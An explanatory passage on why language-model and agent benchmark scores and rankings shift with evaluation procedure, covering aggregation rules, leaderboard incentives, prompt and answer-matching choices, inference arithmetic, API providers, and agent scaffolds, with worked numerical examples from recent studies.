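The method is expensive. The study produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, each the best result from three training settings. Zhang and colleagues reply that evaluators would need fewer benchmarks if the rankings agreed. Some commercial providers also make it hard for customers to fine-tune their models. The method needs training data too, which many newer benchmarks lack. Zhang and colleagues considered only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, and kept only two that require the model to write an answer. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) offers a version that adapts the model by reinforcement learning at test time and needs no separate training set. This version made the rankings on the two mathematics benchmarks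 agree, but the evaluator still has to be able to train the model.

Equal preparation also measures something different from ordinary testing. It measures a model's potential, which should matter to a hospital that plans to adapt a model to its own records. Someone choosing a chatbot to use as sold should care how it performs now, and Zhang and colleagues recommend ordinary testing for that purpose.

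### Combining tasks into one ranking

When tasks disagree, a leaderboard needs a rule for combining them. BIG-bench averages the scores, while HELM compares how often each model beats the others. Suppose three models take three tasks, with these scores in percent:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 69 | 73 | 1.67 |
| B | 70 | 62 | 72 | 68 | 1.33 |
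| C | 59 | 50 | 65 | 58 | 3.00 |

Model A has the best average score because of its 20-point lead on task 1, but Model B has the best average rank because it comes first on two of the three tasks.

Ordering models by average rank also means that adding new models can reverse the order of existing ones. Suppose two weak models join, scoring 80 and 75 on task 1 and about 40 on the other tasks. Model B drops from second to fourth on task 1, so its average rank becomes 2.00. Model A stays at 1.67 and takes first place, although neither A's nor B's scores have changed.

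*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) connects this to a theorem about elections that the economist Kenneth Arrow published around 1950, treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. A fair rule should rank one model above another if every task does, let no single task dictate the result, and order any two models the same way regardless of which other models are included. With at least three models and three tasks, Arrow's theorem implies that no rule based only on rankings can meet all these conditions for every possible pattern of results. If the tasks mostly agree, the conflict may never arise.

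The theorem does not apply to average scores, and adding models cannot change the order of A and B. But ranking by average depends on how widely the models' scores vary on each task. If an evaluator replaced four-fifths of the answers in task 1's key with random ones, A would still be expected to lead on that task, but by 4 points instead of 20. B's leads of 2 and 3 points on the other tasks would then give it the higher average.

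Zhang and Hardt searched for the most damaging changes of this kind in seven benchmarks that average scores, and for the most damaging set of added models in eleven that use ranks. Benchmarks whose tasks disagreed more were also less stable. Among those that average scores, the correlation between disagreement and instability was 0.96 when Zhang and Hardt measured instability as the share of model pairs that changed order. Among those that use ranks, the correlation was 0.61. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has six varied tasks, added noise could reverse the order of 54% of pairs, compared with 12% on the more uniform SuperGLUE.

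This trade-off is an experimental finding about existing benchmarks, not a proven result like Arrow's theorem. The figures describe the worst changes the search could find, so ordinary changes should have less effect. One can also object that adding noise to a task is equivalent to giving it less weight, which is not a trivial change. But benchmark makers seldom justify their weights, and on a varied benchmark the weights can determine which model ranks first.

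Rankings also depend on chance. *The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) resampled the prompts in data modelled on a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and found that the reported winner was truly the best model only 0 to 58% of the time. An error bar on each model does not show which one is best, because that depends on all the models at once. The proposed remedy is to publish a set of plausible winners.

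### When developers aim at the test

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. It applies to a benchmark when practising for the test raises the score more easily than improving the model does. Cohere, a language model developer, reports that models trained on more Chatbot Arena data won more often there, which is one of several cases of leaderboard gaming.

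*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models the problem as a game. Each developer has a model of fixed ability and chooses how much effort to spend preparing it for one benchmark. The developer's payoff is the reward for the model's rank minus the cost of the effort. The question is whether the game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can gain by changing only its own choice.

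Suppose first place is worth 100 and second place 60, and the weaker developer can overtake by spending 10, for a net gain of 30. The stronger developer responds by spending a little too, and the two keep outbidding each other. Eventually one of them would do better to give up and spend nothing. The other can then cut its spending, which makes overtaking cheap again. Chen and colleagues prove that no equilibrium exists whenever overtaking the next model costs less than the higher rank is worth. In any equilibrium that does exist, no developer spends anything and the models rank in order of ability. In this account, an endless race is a greater danger than a stable but wrong ranking. The danger is greatest where scores are close together, as on tests that are nearly solved or far too hard.

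Preparing all models equally for a test can make it impractical for one to overtake another through extra training, because further training brings smaller and smaller gains. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. At the start, 18 extra training steps were enough for one model to overtake another. After every model had trained for 3,000 steps, overtaking would take at least 384,668 more, according to curves fitted to the results.

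The proof assumes that one number captures each model's ability, that developers know one another's abilities, and that scores contain no noise. It also assumes that stronger models stay ahead when everyone prepares equally, and it leaves out strategies in which developers choose their effort at random. The experiment used a single model family, with model size as a stand-in for ability. The remedy requires the same access to models as train-before-test does.

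Another possible defence is to change the questions. In a dynamic benchmark, people collect examples that current models get wrong, developers train on them, and the cycle repeats. Hardt's group proved that progress with this method can stall after a few rounds.

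## Experiments that change the procedure but not the questions

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored far lower on MMLU there than in the LLaMA paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the company's staff looked for the reason by running the same questions through three programs: the original MMLU code, Stanford's HELM, and the EleutherAI harness, which produced the leaderboard's scores.

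All three programs showed the model five worked examples, then the question, four options lettered A to D, and the word "Answer:". The original code began with a sentence naming the subject. HELM kept that sentence and put "Question:" before the question. The EleutherAI harness left the sentence out and added "Choices:" above the options.

The programs differed more in how they read the answer. The original code compared the model's probabilities for the four letters and ignored every other token. HELM took the model's most probable token from its whole vocabulary, so a model that preferred some other word got no mark, even if it ranked the right letter above the other three. The EleutherAI harness added up the log-probabilities of each complete answer, letter and text together, and chose the highest total. These are some of the results, in percent:

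| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA 65B beat Falcon 40B by about seven points under the first two programs and lost by four under the third. GPT-NeoX, which scored close to chance under the first two, gained seven points under the third. Therefore, no fixed correction could convert one kind of MMLU score into another.

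Scoring the complete answers is the most likely cause, since the other two programs agreed to within about a point on these models. But the prompt changed along with the scoring, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Volunteers soon changed the EleutherAI harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face updated the leaderboard, but Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) still lists non-standard prompting by developers among the reasons MMLU scores are hard to compare.

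### Changing one step at a time

To find out which step matters, an evaluator has to change one and hold the others fixed. Berriche and colleagues did this for eight cybersecurity benchmarks, which contain 23 tasks and 48,662 questions. They tested ten models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four open-weight general models, and four models trained for cybersecurity. They looked for 15 failure modes, which are recurring features of a procedure that can change a score without any change in the model's ability. They checked each benchmark for all 15 and found 34 faults out of a possible 120, with at least two in each benchmark.

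The strongest evidence comes from marking stored replies again under a different rule. The replies are identical, so only the rule can explain a change in score. For example, Gemma-4 gave two readable answers to 1,000 questions about the causes of software vulnerabilities in CTI-Bench, and both were right. CTI-Bench divides correct answers by readable ones, which gives a score of 100%. Dividing by all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%.

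Correcting a fault in the prompt or the run settings requires generating new replies. For example, the line-break rule in RedSage-Bench stopped Qwen3.6 in the middle of its reasoning, before it had written an answer. The released code also limited every reply to 100 tokens. Qwen3.6 scored 0.0% in all five groups of questions.

Berriche and colleagues then removed the line-break rule, raised the limit to 2,048 tokens, and deleted the reasoning before looking for the answer. The group scores rose to between 81.4% and 90.1%, an average gain of 85.9 points. The gain measures the combined effect of the three changes, since a 100-token limit might have cut off the reasoning even without the rule. None of the other nine models had this problem.

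SecEval, another of the benchmarks, limits replies to five tokens. Berriche and colleagues accessed GPT-5.4 through Microsoft's Azure service, which rejects any limit below 16. All 2,189 requests failed, and the evaluation code saved each error message as if the model had written it. The code then searched the messages for the letters A to D, sometimes found the right one by chance, and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

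In a few cases they could not isolate the fault, so they compared the affected model's score with the median of the unaffected models. This is weaker evidence, because the models may also differ in ability. With CyberMetric's "ANSWER: X" template, the specialist model Foundation-Sec returned nothing on 490 of 500 questions and scored 1.0%, which is 90.9 points below the median of the unaffected models. The empty replies leave little doubt that something went wrong, but the 90.9 points are only an estimate of how much the fault lowered the score.

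Two of the failure modes concern the questions themselves. Four benchmarks consist almost entirely of factual recall, and some answer keys contain errors like the one in the packet question. The automated checker confirmed 238 errors among the 998 suspicious questions it examined. Berriche and colleagues had picked these questions because the models' answers differed from the key, so their error rate is not an estimate of the rate across the benchmarks.

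### Largest effects and typical effects

The largest effects are startling, but for several faults the median across models is much smaller. The figures below are in percentage points.

| What changed | Benchmark | Largest effect | Median effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match or prefix match | RedSage-Bench | 79.7 | 1.3 |
| Answer probabilities or written answers | RedSage-Bench | 40.9 | 2.8 |
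| No examples, four examples, or a request to reason | AthenaBench (attack techniques) | 40 | 7 |
| Dropping or keeping unreadable answers | AthenaBench (severity scores) | 85.4 | 55.9 |

The models in the first row fall into two groups, which the median doesn't show. Six of the ten changed by less than two points between exact and prefix match, while the other four gained between 24 and 80 points. Those four often add text after the letter, which exact match rejects. So neither 1.3 nor 79.7 is a good prediction for a new model until somebody has looked at how it writes its answers.

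The median gap also depends on which measures we compare. GPT-OSS scores 25.5% on RedSage-Bench's third measure, the letter search, but 0.1% on the other two. Taking each model's widest gap among all three measures raises the median from 1.3 to about 13 points.

A typical effect can also be large, as the last row shows. On AthenaBench's severity task, nine of the ten models gave some answers that the software could not read, and the released code leaves those out of the score. Counting them as the worst possible answers lowered scores by a median of 55.9 points.

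The maxima are a poor estimate of the normal error of a benchmark score, because each is the worst result among up to ten models on a benchmark where the auditors had already found a fault. They found no fault in 86 of the 120 combinations. A score of zero for a strong model is also easy to notice, and somebody would probably investigate it before publishing, whereas a loss of five points looks like an ordinary result.

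### What happens to the rankings

Berriche and colleagues also measured the combined effect of these choices. They ran all the benchmarks under a common procedure, which fixed nine settings wherever the task allowed and used GPT-5.4 to mark the replies. On CyberMetric, the ten models' scores had ranged from 1.0% to 96.8%. Under the common procedure they ranged from 85.2% to 96.2%, so most of the apparent differences in ability had come from the original procedure.

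Nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. There were 35 moves of this size among the 80 combinations of model and benchmark. On MMLU-CS, a 100-question part of MMLU, all four cybersecurity models fell three to seven places, and Gemma-4 rose six. The correlation between old and new rankings, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse, ranged from 0.73 on CyberMetric to −0.47 on MMLU-CS. When Berriche and colleagues resampled the questions, every large move kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. They did not repeat the model runs, so this check does not account for randomness in the replies.

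These figures leave out the two most severe faults because the "original" rankings already use the repaired scores for Qwen3.6 on RedSage-Bench and GPT-5.4 on SecEval. If the rankings had used GPT-5.4's unrepaired score of 0.3%, it would have risen from last place to first on SecEval, and all ten models would have moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark.

GPT-5.4 was both the judge and one of the models being tested. As a check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the other nine models' stored replies again on 22 of the 23 tasks. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of the verdicts, and GPT-5.4 came first under both.

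Even when every model is tested with the same procedure, the ranking can depend on which procedure the evaluator chose. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scores 86.6% when the evaluator compares answer probabilities and 45.7% when the model has to write its answer. For Qwen3.6, the figures are 59.2% and 85.9%. Each method favours a different model, and Berriche and colleagues consider both methods defensible. The experiment shows that the procedure caused the rankings to change, but not that the new rankings are correct.

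### Prompt wording, or rigid marking?

Studies from 2023 and 2024 made prompt wording and layout look like a severe problem. Melanie Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that small formatting changes, such as different spacing or separators, could change LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on a task by up to 76 points. In 2024, Moran Mizrahi and colleagues paraphrased the instructions for 39 tasks and found that both the models' scores and their ranking changed.

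Andong Hua and colleagues replied in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of this sensitivity to prompts came from how the answers were marked. They tested seven models with twelve prompt templates. Rigid answer matching often rejected correct answers phrased in unexpected ways, and how often this happened depended on the prompt. When a language model judged the answers by their meaning, scores varied much less between prompts and the models' rankings were more consistent.

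Rigid marking can distort a score. The research group Epoch AI gives credit for answers to the science questions in GPQA-Diamond only if the model uses the required format. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs. Guessing among the four options should give 25%, so the model must have lost marks for its formatting.

The cybersecurity audit partly supports the reply. Berriche and colleagues separated the effect of new prompts and run settings from that of a new marking rule, and the prompts and settings reordered the models more on five of the eight benchmarks. On AthenaBench, the models' old and new answers gave rankings that correlated at only 0.34 when the same simple program marked both. Marking the new answers with the language model judge instead hardly changed the ranking (a correlation of 0.99). The prompts therefore seem responsible for the reordering, but a simple program also rejects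 correct answers in the wrong format, so part of the prompts' apparent effect may have come from a change in formatting.

Newer models seem less sensitive, at least on simple tests. In December 2025, Epoch AI compared how four software libraries run GPQA-Diamond. Two use prompts with an instruction to think step by step, and one of those also requires a last line in a set format. The third library's prompt includes only the format requirement, and the fourth's just requests the letter of the answer. The default temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, is 0 in one library, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the fourth. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's gpt-oss and got average scores from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much.

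With 198 questions, a score of 77% has a standard error of about three points, so the experiment rules out an effect as large as those of 2023 but could easily miss a difference of three or four points. Epoch AI also limits its conclusion to simple question-and-answer tests. For agents, it found that the choice of scaffold mattered more than any other part of the benchmark's set-up.

### Repeating an evaluation from its recipe

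In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) tested whether another team can repeat an evaluation exactly by following its published procedure. They used HELM, which releases its settings and individual results. They ran three older models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared their results with the official ones, question by question. They could match the questions in 39 of the 42 comparisons.

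All three failures were on Entity-Matching, which uses pairs of product listings. HELM picks 1,000 pairs at random with a fixed seed, a number that makes the random choice repeatable. But a newer version of pandas, the library that prepares the data, put the rows in a different order, so the same seed picked the same positions in the table but not the same pairs. The two sets had no pair in common. Their item numbers still matched perfectly, so comparing the results by item number would not have revealed the problem.

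The largest discrepancy among the comparisons that could be matched came from another line break. On a test of reasoning in plain language, the official records for Pythia contain only empty replies, all scored zero. HELM had sent the requests to an outside provider, Together.ai, whose replies each began with a line break. The recipe ends a reply at a line break, so every reply was cut off before its first word. Batzner and colleagues ran Pythia with a different software library and got real replies, whose scores were low but not zero.

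On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the individual scores agreed for all three models. The recipe asks for random sampling, so some disagreement is normal. If a model has a chance p of getting an item right on each run, two runs agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If a model has a 4% chance of answering each item correctly, two runs would agree 92% of the time, nearly always because both answers were wrong. High agreement between runs therefore does not mean that the model is reliable at the task.

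Batzner and colleagues also describe two scores that share a name but measure different quantities. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. It is

perplexity = exp(L / N)

where L is the model's total loss, the sum of −log p over the tokens that actually occur, and N is the length of the text. Researchers who compress models often use it to check how much quality they have lost. The scripts that came with GPTQ, one compression method, count N in tokens. The EleutherAI harness offers a version that counts words. For Llama-2-7B on the same text, with the same total loss, the first gives 5.47 and the second 8.79.

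For another model, OPT-6.7B, the two values are 10.86 and 12.29. The gap is smaller because the models split text into tokens differently. Calculated from these figures, Llama-2 uses about 1.28 tokens per word and OPT about 1.05. Both values are correct under their own definitions, but a paper that takes one model's perplexity from each source could report a difference that comes largely from the unit of length.

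### The same model from different providers

Companies often rent access to open models instead of running them on their own machines, and several providers may offer the same model. Epoch AI ran popular open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, keeping everything else constant, and averaged four runs for each. The scores differed between providers for every model.

Many of the causes had nothing to do with the model's answers. Some providers refused requests when there were too many, and some returned empty or unfinished replies. Others cut replies off at a lower limit than they advertised. The instruction on how hard gpt-oss should reason never reached Amazon's service, so all three effort levels performed the same. Providers did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, which was new, than with the established Qwen3. This is awkward for independent evaluators, who want to test new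 models as soon as they come out.

In this comparison, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and scored any that still failed as wrong answers. It normally makes sure that no errors remain in the results it publishes on its benchmarking site. The comparison therefore shows what can happen to a careless evaluator, or to a customer whose requests fail, more than it shows the error in Epoch AI's published scores.

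### The software and the arithmetic underneath

Scores still differ when an evaluator downloads the model and runs it locally. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, compared five inference engines, the programs that run a trained model efficiently. With the same weights, hardware and settings for picking tokens, changing the engine moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. The causes included differences in how the engines reuse earlier computation and in their defaults for adjusting token probabilities.

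This figure is also a maximum. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) gives a more general one, based on three models, five such programs, six benchmarks and four ways of generating text. Roughly 39% of the variation that a user sees with default settings can come from the program. The rest comes from random sampling and from each program's default settings, which evaluators can remove by using and reporting the same settings everywhere.

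Sampling at temperature zero, or greedy decoding, means that the model always takes the most probable token. It should give the same reply every time, but in practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them can change the result. Most models run in a number format called BF16, which can represent 1 and about 1.0078 but nothing in between. If the computer adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 takes the sum past the halfway point, so it rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, the sum rounds down to 1 each time.

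Providers process requests in batches, and a batch of a different size may lead the software to add the numbers in a different order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the calculation may be perfectly repeatable for a given batch. But a user cannot control which other requests arrive at the same moment, so the order can vary from run to run.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve set-ups, which combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. In one example, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another set-up the two were almost exactly equal, with "have" just ahead, so the model wrote "have" instead of "know", and everything after that word could differ too.

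On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of a small reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the twelve set-ups. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points, although more than 90% of its replies differed somewhere in wording. Each answer on AIME'24 is worth 3.3 points, so a few changed answers shift the score a lot. On MATH500, the gains and losses mostly cancel out. The two models that were not trained to reason at length varied by less than two points on either test.

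In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), turning a cache on or off changed the generated text in 30 to 52% of cases, depending on the model. Much of the changed text may still contain the same answer, so these figures don't measure how often the answer changed.

The variation caused by arithmetic almost disappeared when Yuan and colleagues did the calculations in FP32, a more precise format, but running a model entirely in FP32 takes twice the memory and time. Software can also keep the order of addition the same whatever the batch. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that this method is substantially slower, and suggests that this may be why people mostly use it for debugging and verification. A less demanding option is to sample at random many times and report the average. With 64 runs per question on AIME'24, the average score of each of the four models varied by less than one point between set-ups.

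Rounding is also unlikely to favour one model over another. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds similar amounts of numerical variation in different models, and concludes that it probably does not explain the differences between their benchmark scores. This can be true even though changing the engine can move scores by up to 16.6 points, because engines also differ in their default settings, which can suit one model better than another.

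### Do the scores that developers publish hold up?

Despite these effects of procedure, the GPQA-Diamond scores that developers announce mostly change little when somebody else runs the test. Epoch AI compared the published score of one leading model from each of eight developers with the score from its own runs. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick, and none of the eight gaps was statistically significant. GPT-5, for instance, had a published score of 85.7% and scored 84.5% in Epoch AI's runs.

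This is the best evidence here about typical errors, because Epoch AI did not choose the models for having problems. It suggests that experienced teams who run a well-known multiple-choice test on leading models get about the same result, even with different prompts. But it covers only one benchmark and the best model from each developer. The standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so a gap smaller than about four to six points would not have counted as significant. Mistral's published figure came from an outside evaluator that the company endorsed. Six of the other seven published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven together averaged a little over a point higher. That difference could be due to chance or to a slight advantage from settings that suit the model.

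There is at least one clear exception. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with an error of about 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings but could not identify which ones, because evaluators often do not publish their prompts and temperatures.

Agreement to within a few points is enough for some comparisons but not others. It is enough to rank GPT-5 above Mistral Large, which scored 51.3% in Epoch AI's runs. But GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 all scored between 84.5% and 87.0%, so a change in procedure could reorder them even if its effect were too small for this study to detect.

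## Experiments with agents: separating the model from its software

A model usually answers a GPQA-Diamond question in one reply, but an agent may take dozens of steps to fix a bug, and the software around the model, called the scaffold, manages all of them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks that software developers checked for clarity. Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold on this benchmark can change GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

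### What the scaffold does at each step

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, describe a scaffold as three procedures, C, U and T, that work around a model π:

cₜ = C(sₜ),  aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ),  (oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ U(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the work at step t, including the history, the files and the remaining budget. C selects what the model sees, cₜ. The model replies with an action, aₜ, which is the only step it performs. U carries out the action, collects the result, oₜ, and updates the state. The loop repeats until the stopping rule, T, ends it.

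In a bug-fixing task, C puts the bug report, a list of tools and the earlier steps into the prompt. The model might output a request to search the code for a function. U checks the format of the request, runs the search and adds the result to the history. If the history grows too long, the scaffold may summarise it or drop the oldest parts. When the model submits its fix or reaches a limit, hidden tests check whether the bug is gone.

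Small choices in this loop can have large effects. Wang and colleagues built a simple scaffold with parts they could switch off one at a time. In one version, the model had to search for a tool and then call it through a general command. Qwen3.6 usually found the right tool but called it by its own name, and the scaffold rejected the call. This happened in 95 of 96 runs on medical calculations, and the model used three times as many tokens to get the same score. In another version, the scaffold stopped summarising old steps. Qwen3.6's success rate on browser tasks fell from 44% to about 5%, because the history overflowed the input limit in most runs. The researchers had set that limit low so that summarising would matter. Under the models' normal limits, the five ready-made scaffolds they also tested rarely needed to summarise.

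### Do scaffolds vary more than models?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the scaffold often affects scores on long tasks more than the choice between models of similar strength does. They begin with public results on SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer coding tasks, where six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in the same standard scaffold, a range of 4.9 points. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 45.9% in that scaffold and 9.5 points higher, 55.4%, in Claude Code, its developer's own product.

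The two ranges come from different kinds of selection. The first covers six leading models, which are bound to score close together, and including an older model would have widened it. The second covers one model with two scaffolds. The comparison still shows that changing the scaffold can affect scores more than switching between leading models, which is the difference most leaderboard readers care about.

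To separate the effects properly, an evaluator can run every model in every scaffold, which statisticians call a factorial design. Suppose two models produce these scores, in percent:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Model B | 50 | 52 | 51 |
| Average | 45 | 56 | 50.5 |

Each score is the sum of the overall average, a model effect, a scaffold effect and an interaction, which is the remainder. The models' averages lie 0.5 points either side of the overall average of 50.5, so the variance due to the model is 0.5² = 0.25. The scaffolds' averages lie 5.5 points either side, so the variance due to the scaffold is 5.5² = 30.25. From these two effects, we would expect model A to score 50.5 − 0.5 − 5.5 = 44.5 in scaffold 1. It scores 40, so the interaction is −4.5. The other three interactions are also 4.5 points in size, so the variance due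 to the interaction is 4.5² = 20.25. The three parts add up to the total variance of 50.75.

The choice of model matters, even though the model accounts for only 0.5% of the variance. Model B leads by 10 points in scaffold 1, and model A leads by 8 in scaffold 2, so the two leads nearly cancel out when scores are averaged across the scaffolds.

Zhang and colleagues ran a factorial experiment with three models and three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold kept the whole history and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved one summarised old steps, offered fewer tools and retried after some errors. The full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state. The step limit and the testing environment stayed the same. These are the average scores from two runs, in percent:

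| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the scaffold while keeping the model fixed gave an average variance of 18.48, which is 7.8 times the 2.37 from changing the model while keeping the scaffold fixed. Both figures include the interaction between model and scaffold. Splitting the variance of the nine scores as in the example above gives about 0.6 for the model, 16.7 for the scaffold and 1.8 for the interaction.

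Zhang and colleagues also count six ranking reversals among nine possible comparisons, but this evidence is weak. Three depend on a lead of half a point, or one solved task in 200 attempts, and those pairs of models were tied in the first run. The other three depend on leads of 2 to 5 points, which could also be luck with only 100 tasks. The scaffold's effect is much clearer, since the full version beat the minimal one by at least 8 points for every model in both runs.

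The ratio of 7.8 depends on the study's design, because Zhang and colleagues chose models with almost equal scores on a coding leaderboard and deliberately made the scaffolds different. They do not claim that the ratio applies elsewhere.

### The case that the model matters more

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, extends the Rasch model and reaches nearly the opposite result. In this extension, the log-odds that an agent solves a task equal the language model's ability, plus an effect of the scaffold, plus an effect of the particular model-scaffold pair, minus the task's difficulty. Across 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, the language model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 38% and the pair for 9%.

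However, 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so the data could not separate the two effects for most of them. Bulut therefore kept only a subset of 35 runs in which every model appeared in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold had at least two models. The model's share rose to 81%, and the scaffold's fell to 14% (95% interval 2 to 39%). On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks on which models and scaffolds overlap much more, the shares across all 143 runs were 88% for the model, 8% for the scaffold and 4% for the pair.

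These are records of what teams chose to submit, and teams choose models and scaffolds together, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. In a controlled comparison, Wang and colleagues ran each of five open-weight models in each of five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times per task, for 8,025 runs in all. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%. On questions about long patient histories, the scaffold and interaction together accounted for 40%. No scaffold was best for every model.

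Much of the scaffold effect came from whether the agent gave an answer at all. On the two kinds of task that asked for an answer, the share of questions a model answered differed by up to 54 percentage points between scaffolds. On questions it answered in every scaffold, its scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. A low score may therefore mean the scaffold ran out of time, not that the model lacked the knowledge.

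Other comparisons suggest that the scaffold matters more than the model. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, changing the scaffold around one model raised its score by 11.0 points, while two changes of model within a fixed scaffold changed the score by 5.1 and 6.0 points. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared four scaffolds on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and found that one model's score varied by 27 points. But the comparison used only 15 tasks, and repeating one run with identical settings moved its score from 73% to 87%, about half the variation found between scaffolds.

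These results conflict less than they seem to, because the share of variance each factor explains depends on which models and scaffolds are in the sample. Bulut's SWE-bench runs date from 2023 to 2026 and solved between 0.4% and 79.2% of the tasks, while the three models in the factorial experiment had averages within two points of one another. The model will therefore account for more of the variance in Bulut's sample.

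A small share can also mean a large difference in points. On Terminal-Bench, the scaffold's 8% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.47 logits. If an agent solves a task half the time, a scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise its chance of success to about 62%. The effect on the whole score is smaller, since many tasks are too easy or too hard for the scaffold to matter. Someone choosing between an old model and a new one should probably look first at the model, but between two leading models, the scaffold may well determine which scores higher.

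Zhang and colleagues dispute the idea that better models need less help from scaffolds, noting that scaffolds have become more complex as models have improved. But Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists three models with scores of 96 to 97% by September 2026, all using mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple scaffold. Another scaffold could add at most a few points to those scores, although Bulut warns that models may have seen public tasks like these in training. It is still unclear whether better models need less help from scaffolds on harder tasks.

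### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) set out to do for agents what HELM did for language models. Their evaluation harness can run many scaffolds on hundreds of virtual machines at once, and it records every model call and its price. They used it for 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Previously, only two of these benchmarks had results for four or more of the models in the same scaffold.

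On some benchmarks, researchers compared a scaffold designed for the task with a general-purpose one. The specialised scaffold did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research. Zhang and colleagues cite leaderboard results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the bug-fixing tasks with the specialised scaffold and 34% with the general-purpose one. The general-purpose scaffold was usually cheaper.

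On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better in a scaffold called BrowserUse, while OpenAI's did better in one called SeeAct. Using either scaffold for all the models would therefore have favoured one company. Price varied much more than accuracy. GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse cost $1,577, but their scores differed by only two percentage points. Because these runs used different models as well as different scaffolds, they do not show how much of the extra cost came from the scaffold.

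Increasing a model's reasoning effort, another setting that evaluators must choose, did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Kapoor and colleagues also found that a scaffold supplied with TAU-bench, a customer-service test, had real test items among its worked examples. They had already paid for the runs and had to discard the results.

A scaffold's instructions can also contradict the benchmark's. Agents in AssistantBench are supposed to return a blank answer if they can't find the information. One scaffold's instructions were to give an answer anyway and mark the task as unsuccessful in a separate field. Some models then explained why they were not answering, and the benchmark scored these explanations as wrong answers.

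### The computer that the agent uses

An agent runs programs, unlike a model answering a multiple-choice question, and a program may fail because the computer has too little memory. Anthropic calls the resulting differences in scores infrastructure noise. In a 2026 experiment, it ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources, keeping the model, scaffold and tasks the same. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026), the levels were a strict limit at the specified amount, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5 times that amount, and no limit.

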